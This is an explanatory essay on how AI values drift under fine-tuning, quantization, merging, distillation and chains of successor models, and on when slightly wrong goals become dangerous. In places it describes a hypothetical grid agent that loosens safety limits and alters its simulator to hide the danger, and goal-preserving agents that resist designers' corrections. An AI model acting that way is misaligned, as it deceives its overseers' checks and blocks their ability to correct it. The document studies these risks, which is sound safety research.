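How quickly a model's weights change may also matter. Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code with training steps at 0.03 times the usual size. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, but 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared. They tried only one reduced step size, so they couldn't plot a curve, and OpenAI doesn't let outsiders measure how far GPT-4o's weights moved.

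### Ordinary training can move values or leave them alone

Most fine-tuning involves no deliberately bad data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models express during normal post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

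Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia's team found that this stage changed opinions quickly. When they trained a Llama model with three billion weights on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of artificial exercises, hardly made it more neutral but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

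About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models picked up these tendencies as they learned to follow instructions, though neither dataset was meant to teach political opinions. Some of the new neutrality may be a habit of phrasing, since the chatbot whose replies WildChat records often declined to take sides.

The next stage is preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring the better one. With two standard datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found "minimal to no value drift". That slightly understates the drift, because one version of the method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. But most of the shifts they list were no larger than 0.2, and many were close to zero.

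This is because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and length, so training on them does little to change a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues tested this by creating pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, direct preference optimisation, a popular method, shifted support on immigration by 0.53, more than supervised fine-tuning had. Proximal policy optimisation, another popular method, still produced almost no shift, probably because it penalises a model for departing from its earlier answers. Soligo's team used a similar penalty to keep a model trained to give bad medical advice from behaving badly in other areas.

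Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. It applied supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later training stages, to pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of safety and reward hacking. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

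The total effect of post-training also varies between models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places models on a map of values and measures how far each one moves between its pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions. Two Llama 2 models moved by less than 0.2, while Llama 3.1 8B moved by 6.0. The mapping technique reduces many dimensions to a few and can distort distances, so the size of this difference is only a rough guide.

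Wang and colleagues found that just 5 to 10 training steps on ordinary, harmless text written by people made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned.

### Rounding, pruning and merging the weights

Developers also change models without training them. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Researchers can round the same model's weights more and more coarsely, so quantization is close to an ideal test of smoothness.

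Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, gave three models 12,148 questions about social groups, such as which of two people was bad with technology. The questions never contain enough information, so the right answer is always "unknown". The researchers asked each question five times and picked out those on which the full-precision model never gave the stereotyped answer. They then counted how many of these drew at least one stereotyped answer after rounding:

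| Bits per weight | Approximate rounding error (8-bit = 1) | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 2.2% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 32 | 6.0% | 17.7% | 21.1% |

Plotted against the number of bits, newly stereotyped questions seem to rise sharply between 4 bits and 3. But each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, and the rise is less abrupt when plotted against that error. From 4 bits to 3, as the error doubled, the number of these questions rose about threefold in Qwen and Mistral and sixfold in Phi. The scale used to measure the change to a model can therefore create an apparent jump, as can a cut-off applied to the outcome.

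The overall share of stereotyped answers rose only from 17.5% to 24.2%, partly because questions that had always received stereotyped answers received them less often after heavy rounding. This looks more like a general loss of precision than a new prejudice. "Unknown" answers, which take some care to get right, became less common, and Phi also became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

*UniComp* (2026) tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a wider range of ethical questions, with the original model's overall score set at 100. Two methods of rounding the weights to 4 bits gave scores of 100.3 and 99.3. Pruning, which deletes weights, lowered the score more, and by an amount that depended on which weights were deleted. SparseGPT, a pruning method, gave 96.3 when it deleted half the weights wherever they mattered least, but 82.5 when it deleted exactly two in every group of four.

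Even the lower score doesn't necessarily reflect worse values. The more heavily damaged model did slightly better than the original on one set of moral judgements. Most of the drop in its score came from questions about its awareness of emotions, perspectives and its own abilities, where it fell from 81 to 42.

Merging combines the weights of several models, or takes a set of weight changes from one model and adds it to another. *Personality Vector* (2025) used merging to give models different personalities, adding each set of changes at strengths from 0.1 to 2.0. Adding a single personality made no notable difference to how well a model followed instructions at any strength, so a developer who tested only that ability could miss a deliberate change to the model's personality. With five personalities at once, performance fell when the combined strength exceeded 2.0.

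## From slightly different goals to different choices and outcomes

Even if a change to a mind's makeup alters its values only slightly, the mind may act very differently, because choosing means taking one option and dropping the rest. To study how values lead to choices, researchers often represent values as a goal, a rule that scores every option, and assume that the mind takes the option with the highest score.

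### The best option can switch suddenly

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analysed this problem for AI systems that learn from rewards. An option's score includes the reward it brings at once and the rewards it makes possible later. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If no reward changes by more than δ, no option's score can change by more than

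δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ)

The scores satisfy a Lipschitz bound with L = 1/(1 − γ), so a change of δ moves them by at most 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99. This bound is small enough to be useful, unlike the extremely large bound for neural networks.

No such bound applies to the choice itself. Suppose option A scores 10.00 and option B scores 9.99, so the mind takes A. If a slight change in its values adds 0.02 to B's score, B has 10.01 and the mind takes B instead. If B had started at 9.50, the same change would not have altered the choice. Xu proves in general that when one option is clearly the best, a small enough change in the rewards leaves the choice the same, but when two options tie, an arbitrarily small change can decide between them.

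How often this matters depends on how common near-ties are. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) think sudden switches are rare. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid earns a reward of *c* times its horizontal position. It should go right when *c* is positive and left when *c* is negative, so a small change in *c* can change the best direction only when *c* is near zero. They say one could contrive a task with many more switches, but that they don't see such tasks in practice.

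Xu expects many more ties in language models, because several wordings are often equally good. A reward that only checks the final answer also gives the same score to every line of reasoning that reaches it, including dishonest ones. Both views may be right, since a reward based on a fine-grained measure, such as distance, will produce fewer ties than one that only records success or failure.

Xu also tested the idea by training a model with 72 billion weights on three reward models, which scored its answers for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly changing the safety scores shifted the results on a range of safety and human-values tests, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Xu did not measure how slight the change to the safety scores was and acknowledges that random noise in training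 also makes one run differ from another.

### A near-tie for one mind may matter greatly to others

The mind that switched from A to B lost only 0.01 as measured by its old values. It was nearly indifferent between the two, which is why such a small change in its values could change its choice. But a tiny change in one person's values can have a large effect on someone else. If A and B are sites for a new clinic in two different towns, the planner may hardly care which is chosen, while the patients in each town care very much.

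In a large group, these switches usually average out. Suppose a million voters compare two parties, and the gaps between their scores for the parties are spread evenly from −10 to +10. Shifting every gap by 0.02 towards one party changes about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, because only those voters were close enough to a tie. The vote share therefore moves smoothly with the voters' values, and a small shift changes the winner only if the election was nearly tied.

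A million copies of one AI model do not average out in this way. If they face the same question and always take the highest-scoring option, they are all equally close to the tie, so a small change that makes one switch makes them all switch.

### Choosing with some randomness

A mind can avoid sudden switches by choosing partly at random, with better options more likely. For two options, a common rule gives the chance of choosing A as

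p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

where Δ is A's score minus B's, and τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. In the example above, Δ goes from 0.01 to −0.01:

| Temperature | Chance of choosing A before the change | Chance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| τ = 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

The relation is smooth in both rows, but at the lower temperature it is so steep that it still behaves like a switch. Xu proves that the chance of any choice can change by at most 1/(2τ(1 − γ)) times the change in reward. For a one-off choice, where γ is 0, this limit is 10 percentage points at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.001 it is 1,000 percentage points, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 100.

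The drawback of this stability is that the mind sometimes takes a worse option. At τ = 0.1, if an option is worth 0.5 less than the best one, the mind takes it less than 1% as often. But if there are 1,000 such options, it takes one of them 87% of the time. A language model chooses among a huge number of possible answers, so this problem can be serious. Xu warns that extra randomness can make a model's answers less decisive and may let through more content that is subtly wrong or invented.

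Randomness also smooths only the probabilities, not the outcome. A planner who picks the clinic's site by a weighted coin toss still builds it in one town. If the planner decides only once and nobody can undo the decision, the town that loses gains little from having had a 47.5% chance.

### Why a slightly wrong goal can be safe

There is a reassuring result about how much a mind can lose by pursuing the wrong goal. Let *u* be the right goal and *v* the wrong one, and suppose that their scores differ by at most ε on every option. Let *a* be the best option according to *u*, and *b* the best according to *v*. Then:

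- u(b) ≥ v(b) − ε, because the goals differ by at most ε on *b*
- v(b) ≥ v(a), because *b* is the best option according to *v*
- v(a) ≥ u(a) − ε, because the goals differ by at most ε on *a*

Together these give u(b) ≥ u(a) − 2ε. A mind that pursues the wrong goal perfectly therefore loses at most 2ε, as measured by the right goal.

In a task with many steps, the loss is at most 2ε per step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. This total can be large if the mind looks far ahead, but the total reward available grows by the same factor, so the share of reward the mind can lose does not grow.

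The proof holds for any number of options and any level of intelligence. If two goals are close on every option, even a superintelligent mind can pursue the wrong one without doing much harm by the standard of the right one. A small difference in values can cause a disaster only if the goals differ greatly on at least one option that the mind can reach.

### Right on 999 options out of 1,000

Two goals can agree almost everywhere and still differ greatly on one option. Suppose that 999 options have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal, scores all of them correctly. One more option has a true value of 0, but the proxy scores it 11. The average error across all 1,000 options is only 0.011 points.

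A mind that looks at a few options at random will probably never see the bad one. A mind that looks at all of them will choose it every time:

| Options examined | Chance of finding the bad one | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

Examining a few options helps a lot, but examining more than about 30 does more harm than good. If the bad option were worth −1,000 instead of 0, examining even ten options would be worse on average than picking one at random.

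This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same rise and fall in many simulated tasks and gives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall.

The bad option need not look suspicious in ordinary use. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt:

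| Answer | How often the model gives it at first | True acceptability | Score from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

At first, a higher score usually means a better answer, and acceptability averages 0.74. Maximising the reward makes the model always give the third answer, so acceptability drops to 0.40. Average acceptability instead rises to 0.82 under weaker optimisation, which multiplies each answer's frequency by e^(score/0.1) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

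Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low average error in a reward model guarantees a small loss, even in the worst case. But they showed that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a system that performs badly, mainly because optimisation moves the system into situations that were rare in the data.

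The example with 1,000 options shows how low "sufficiently low" may have to be. If all the options are equally common in the data, an average error of 0.011 allows an error of up to 11 on a single option. To guarantee that no option is off by more than 0.1, the average error would have to be at most 0.0001. With a billion equally common options, the limit would be one ten-billionth.

The size of the rare errors matters too. If exam marks reflect ability plus a little luck, the student with the top mark is probably able. But if a clerical fault adds a million marks to one paper in a thousand, the top mark goes to a student whose paper had the fault, whatever their ability. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar mathematical result, in which hard optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as very large errors become more common relative to very large true values.

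### Is human value fragile?

The best-known argument that small differences in values are dangerous comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a powerful mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries without caring whether it had really made any. A third might make real discoveries in a universe where nobody was conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concluded that a future not shaped in detail by human morals would contain almost nothing of worth.

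These examples don't contradict the 2ε result, because the goals in them are not close on every option. They are close only in the sense that few values are missing. In ordinary life, enjoyable experiences come with variety, so a mind without boredom would agree with people about most everyday choices. But it would disagree with them almost completely about an endless replay of one experience.

A simple model shows why a missing value can be so much worse than a distorted one. Suppose that a mind has ten units of effort to divide between enjoyment and variety, and that people judge the result by multiplying the two. The best split is five and five, which gives 25. Now suppose that the mind gives enjoyment too much weight and divides its effort in proportion to the weights:

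| Weight on enjoyment | Enjoyment × variety | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 × 5 | 25 |
| 60% | 6 × 4 | 24 |
| 70% | 7 × 3 | 21 |
| 90% | 9 × 1 | 9 |
| 100% | 10 × 0 | 0 |

A mind that gets the weights somewhat wrong loses 4% or 16% of the possible worth, while one that leaves out variety loses all of it. A mind that gives variety a weight of only 10% still keeps more than a third.

The result also depends on multiplying enjoyment by variety, which makes both essential, because no amount of one can make up for losing the other. If people added the square root of enjoyment to the square root of variety, a mind that ignored variety would still achieve 71% of the best result. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works only if some human values are essential in this way. That is plausible for consciousness but less obvious for boredom. Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content to repeat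 a perfect experience endlessly.

*Value is Fragile* claims that more than one such omission would be fatal on its own, though not every one would: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky went further elsewhere, suggesting that mutating an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would make the value of the resulting future fall rapidly. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because the loss of value depends on which part of the description changes.

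### Would a trained AI make that kind of mistake?

In 2019, the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether realistic errors would resemble Yudkowsky's examples, in which someone tries to write down human values and forgets one. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention the nostrils. An AI system that has learned from many photographs may represent faces imperfectly, but it rarely leaves out the nostrils. Grace guessed that values learned from data would be wrong in this milder way, and that people might still find a future built on them wonderful, even if it was not the best possible.

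Grace's comparison is a good argument against assuming that every error is an omission, but it concerns typical faces, and a mind that optimises hard doesn't look for typical cases. One participant in the discussion that followed asked what happens when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a vision network. They often get noise and meaningless fine patterns. A network can recognise ordinary faces well and still give its highest score to something that no person would call a face.

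Another participant objected that the difference in values might not be small. If an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, good behaviour in training does nothing to keep its real goals close to theirs. This objection is serious, but it is to the premise that values have changed only slightly.

John Wentworth, who had argued that nobody knows the right way to measure distance between values, later offered a simple picture of when a small error would be harmless. Imagine the possible states of the world as a landscape, with height showing how good each state is and the best state at the top of a hill. The hill falls away steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. A mind with a slightly wrong goal will aim for a point a little way from the top. Near the top, the loss is approximately

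loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

where curvature measures how sharply the ground bends downwards in that direction. If the mind misses by 1 unit in a direction with a curvature of 0.02, it loses 0.01. In a direction with a curvature of 20, the same miss costs 10. The values in the table above behave like this, since moving one unit of effort away from the best split costs 1, and moving two units costs 4.

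Wentworth added that outside limits can make a wrong goal safe. If the only changes the mind can make lie in the flat directions, it will stay near the top whatever it wants. Wentworth also warned that the model has many problems. The most important one for this debate is that the formula works only close to the top. A proxy that gives its highest score to a distant point, as in the example with 1,000 options, can send the mind to another part of the landscape.

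### How hard does the mind optimise?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thought that both sides were arguing about an incomplete question. Turner took fragility to mean how much the outcome changes when someone's motives change, given how the rest of the world works. "Is value fragile?" therefore can't be answered without specifying the change in motives, the kind of mind and the society around it. People who agree completely about human values may still answer differently, saying yes if they imagine a single AI system that takes over the world and maximises one goal, or no if they imagine many AI systems under human supervision.

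The same flawed goal can be disastrous in one kind of mind and nearly harmless in another. Turner mentions the quantilizer, a design that picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. Among the 1,000 options above, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth has a 1% chance of choosing the bad option, and its choices are worth 9.4 on average. A maximiser with the same proxy gets 0. But if the bad option were catastrophic, even a 1% chance might be far too high.

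Carlsmith examines how much of the argument for fragility depends on extreme optimisation. Within a limited set of options, those that score well on a slightly wrong goal may also score well on the right one. A more powerful mind searches a far larger set, where a top score on the wrong goal may be no evidence of a high score on the right one. The outcome is then about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, because it doesn't establish when or why the two scores stop being related.

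Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes, but further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but at the extreme, a utilitarian might fill the universe with blissful rats while a religious believer might want everyone to sing hymns for ever.

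This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to AI, so it seems to apply to people as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about much of daily life, but only negative utilitarians would be satisfied with an empty universe. Taken far enough, the argument even implies that people shouldn't trust their own future selves, who might have changed slightly after reading a book. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and points out that people with different values live together partly because nobody has the power to remake the whole world.

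Extreme optimisation isn't always necessary for a bad outcome. A mind that wants only paperclips would produce little that people care about even if it worked half-heartedly, but its goal is very different from human values. An AI system might instead try to be helpful and honest but have a slightly odd idea of honesty. Carlsmith thinks it is much less clear how much optimisation would be needed before that system's actions went badly wrong.

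In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to make the argument precise. They describe a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits, then alter the simulator to hide the danger. An agent that acted at random would rarely get a software change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

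They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. In the grid example, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions because the agent couldn't reach most of them. They also prove that, even with little information, pursuing some proxy with limited force does better than not optimising at all, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

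The main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, so two nearly identical futures could be a paradise and a disaster. Human values aren't like that, since someone who likes a world will usually like the same world with one more tree. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share one value, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Their theorem is strong evidence that a goal with large gaps is dangerous in a capable agent, but it doesn't show that a goal close to human values everywhere would be.

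### Which differences are harmless?

The answer depends on both the kind of difference and the pressure of optimisation:

| Difference between the two goals | Choice among a few familiar options | Unlimited search |
|---|---|---|
| At most ε on every option | Loses at most 2ε | Loses at most 2ε |
| Somewhat different weights, with nothing missing | Usually a small loss | Usually a small loss, if each value has diminishing returns |
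| Close on average, far apart on rare options | Usually harmless | Can be disastrous |
| One essential value missing | Often harmless, because familiar options include it anyway | Probably disastrous |

Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for the last row, and Grace's doubts are reasonable for a mind whose errors fit the second row. Most small differences between people are harmless whichever row they fit, because a person can usually choose only among a few familiar options, and other people can block the worst ones. A mind powerful enough to escape those limits would be safe only if its values were close to people's on every option available to it.

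A questionnaire or a set of test prompts can't establish that much, because it measures agreement on a sample of questions, which is evidence about the average. Two minds that agree throughout a test may therefore have goals that belong in either the first row or the third, and the difference may not appear until one of them can search much more widely.

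## Successor systems: many small modifications in a row

A successor system is a mind made by modifying, retraining or copying an earlier one. Each mind in a long line of successors may be close to the one before it, yet the last may have little in common with the first. Scott Alexander illustrates this danger in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*.

Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. He does accept $1 million to take a milder pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder, since a man so close to Gandhi is unlikely to hurt anybody and the money could save lives. Suppose he would take five of these pills but no more. After five, he cares slightly less about pacifism, so he is willing to take another five. The same thing happens at 90%, and after 20 rounds none of his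 original reluctance is left.

This assumes that each pill removes one of the original 100 points of reluctance. If each pill instead removed 1% of the remaining reluctance, Gandhi's reluctance would fall more slowly but still nearly disappear. He would have 37% of it left after 100 pills and 1% after about 460.

Gandhi ends up there because the earlier pills have already changed the person who judges the next one. If the original Gandhi decided about every pill, he would stop at five. Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a dividing line that Gandhi commits to in advance. For instance, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi ever takes a sixth pill, and those instructions would stay the same even as the pills changed him.

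### How small steps add up

Suppose each version of a mind differs from the last by 0.05 on some value, measured in standard deviations between people. After 100 steps in the same direction, the total change is 5.0, more than four times the average difference between two strangers (about 1.1). If each step is equally likely to go either way, most of the steps cancel out, and the typical distance from the start is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, less than half the average difference between strangers.

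Real modifications may be neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly random, so the last column shows the average shift if 55% of the steps go one way and 45% the other:

| Steps | All in one direction | Random | 55% in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

Over ten steps, random scatter hides the slight bias. Over 1,000 steps, the accumulated bias is three times as large as the scatter, because the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps while the scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

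Training is likely to be biased. A company that rewards agreeable answers in one version will probably reward them in the next, just as Gandhi was always paid to change in the same direction. People's values tend to return to a settled position, which limits their drift, but a line of retrained models may not have this tendency unless developers build it in.

### Comparing with the parent or with the original

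If each version differs from its predecessor by 0.05 and the test can't detect differences smaller than 0.1, all 100 versions will pass when a developer compares each one only with its predecessor. If every step went in the same direction, a comparison with the original would reveal the change by the third version, which is 0.15 away.

Comparing versions with the original is also much cheaper. Suppose that the first version gives harmful advice in 1% of its answers and that each later version adds 0.05 percentage points. To tell 1% from 1.05%, a developer would need about 640,000 answers from each of the two versions. By the hundredth modification the rate is 6%, and about 210 answers from each version are enough to tell it from the original. (Both figures allow an 80% chance of catching the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.)

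The 2ε bound also weakens with each modification. If each version's goal differs from its predecessor's by at most ε on every option, the goal after 100 modifications may differ from the original by 100ε, and a mind that pursues the final goal could lose up to 200ε by the original goal's standard.

AI developers can keep the original weights and ask the first and latest versions the same new question. Researchers who study people can't do this, because they can't interview someone's younger self. But some of the differences between versions will be improvements, so somebody has to decide which ones are faults. If the original had bad values, a developer who keeps correcting later versions to match it will preserve those values.

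### Would a mind protect its own goals?

Gandhi could have avoided the slope by thinking about what his later selves would do. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the rules by which they score outcomes, from modification. A system will usually achieve more of its current goals if its future self has the same goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being modified to also play checkers, because it would then play less chess.

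There are exceptions. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and one that had lost a war might accept changes to its goals to avoid being destroyed. Gandhi's bargain resembles the first case, since he gives up a little of one goal to get money for his other goals.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent that takes an action can also choose the goal or the decision rule that its next self will have. The agents differ in how they evaluate the result:

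| Agent | Goal by which it judges the future | Who it assumes will make its later choices | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its modified self | Avoids harmful changes |

Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets one command rewrite its goal so that every situation gets a perfect score. The hedonistic agent enters the command because its future self will be completely satisfied. The ignorant agent may or may not enter it, because it doesn't realise the change would affect how it plays. The realistic agent doesn't enter it, because it sees that its future self would stop trying to win at chess, which is bad by its present goal.

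The realistic agent values a choice as

value = expected [*u*₁(next result) + γ × value, by *u*₁, of what its modified self will go on to do]

where *u*₁ is its original goal and γ is the discount factor. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing perfectly, every later version of it will also choose perfectly by the original goal. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations.

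When deciding whether to take the first pill, a realistic Gandhi would also weigh the effects of all the pills his later selves would take. He would either refuse the first pill or commit himself to a limit before taking it. The Gandhi of the story is closer to the ignorant agent, because he foresees how each pill will affect his conduct but not how it will affect his later decisions about pills.

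However, the theorem applies only to an agent that knows exactly what each modification will do and chooses perfectly. It therefore doesn't cover changes with unforeseen side effects, such as the broad effects of training a model on insecure code, which experts failed to predict.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its goal to change as it learned more about what they wanted, it may modify itself so that it stops learning.

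### Trusting a successor that one can't predict

A mind can't work out in advance everything a more intelligent successor will do, because that would require being as intelligent as the successor, so it has to trust the successor on more general grounds. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which in turn approve similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

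Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the two use the same axioms, the agent must in effect prove that its own proofs are always right. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true" only for statements X that it can already prove. The agent could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

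Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the Löbian obstacle. The paper gives technical ways around it for agents that reason with logical certainty, but leaves the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities, as any agent in the real world must.

Yudkowsky wants something like proof because risks accumulate. If each modification has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting a mind's goals, the total risk is about 10% after 100 modifications and 63% after 1,000. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 modifications, the risk of each would have to be about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, a developer would need to see about 300,000 similar modifications without a failure. A good average score on a set of test problems is far too little evidence to establish a risk that low. A valid proof doesn't add a new chance of failure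 at every step if its axioms are true.

One commenter on the work objected that AI has so many possible designs that research on a single one will almost certainly prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky conceded that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, but compared it to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build a real chess computer from that description, he argued, but someone who can't give it is confused about chess. The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2013, since the leading AI systems are neural networks, whose goals nobody has written down as axioms. But small risks still add up over many modifications, whatever the design.

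### Edited brain emulations

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses another kind of successor, the brain emulation. Its makers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run the copy on a computer. They might then adjust its motivation with the digital equivalent of drugs. Bostrom leaves open whether such adjustments could be precise enough to keep an emulation safe as it became far more intelligent.

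Human brains keep working through ageing and many injuries, but a participant in an online discussion of the book argued that this does not show an emulation would tolerate such changes well. Evolution made brains robust against the problems animals encounter, and our ancestors never had to survive a change to a single type of receptor throughout the brain. The scan could also go wrong by recording the brain at the wrong level of detail.

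A single dose of the antidepressant citalopram raised the amount volunteers would pay to prevent an electric shock by about two-thirds, which gives some support to this worry. The drug's effect wore off, but a change to an emulation's code would last until somebody reversed it.

To keep the total risk of a billion edits at 1%, an emulation that wanted to improve itself could allow each edit a risk of only one in 100 billion. In another exchange, a participant expected that the emulation would either be careless and end up with very different values, or be careful and never make a billion edits. Backups would help if the emulation's makers noticed what had gone wrong, because they could test each edit on a copy and keep the original to judge the result.

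### Traits that pass between real models

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours.

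Models also produce training data for other models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up traits unrelated to the subject of those outputs, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud's team told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on what was left. The student then preferred owls too.

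The effect was strongest when teacher and student had started as the same model, and a simplified version of Cloud's mathematical argument shows why. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ, and that this changes its outputs on the training text by *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is the step size. The student's progress in the teacher's direction is then

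Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards it or leaves it equally far along that direction. A student that starts from different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Blank and colleagues looked for the same process inside the network. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations, and found that training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When they cancelled that shift in the trained student, more than half of the preference disappeared. When they removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

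The same direction can make the model prefer owls more and slightly change which numbers it writes, in a way peculiar to that model. The student learns the direction from the numbers, and with it the preference for owls. This also explains why some traits don't transfer. In one model, adding the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made it name those animals as favourites, and its students didn't learn to prefer them either.

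*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation, in which the teacher model behaves much like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, so only a student model with nearly the same internal structure can recover the preference from them. If so, shuffling or paraphrasing the data should destroy the signal, as it did in some earlier experiments.

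Later work shows that a shared starting point is less essential than it first seemed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models that differed in their initial random weights, in the order of their pre-training data, or in both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in every control student, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those cases:

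| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

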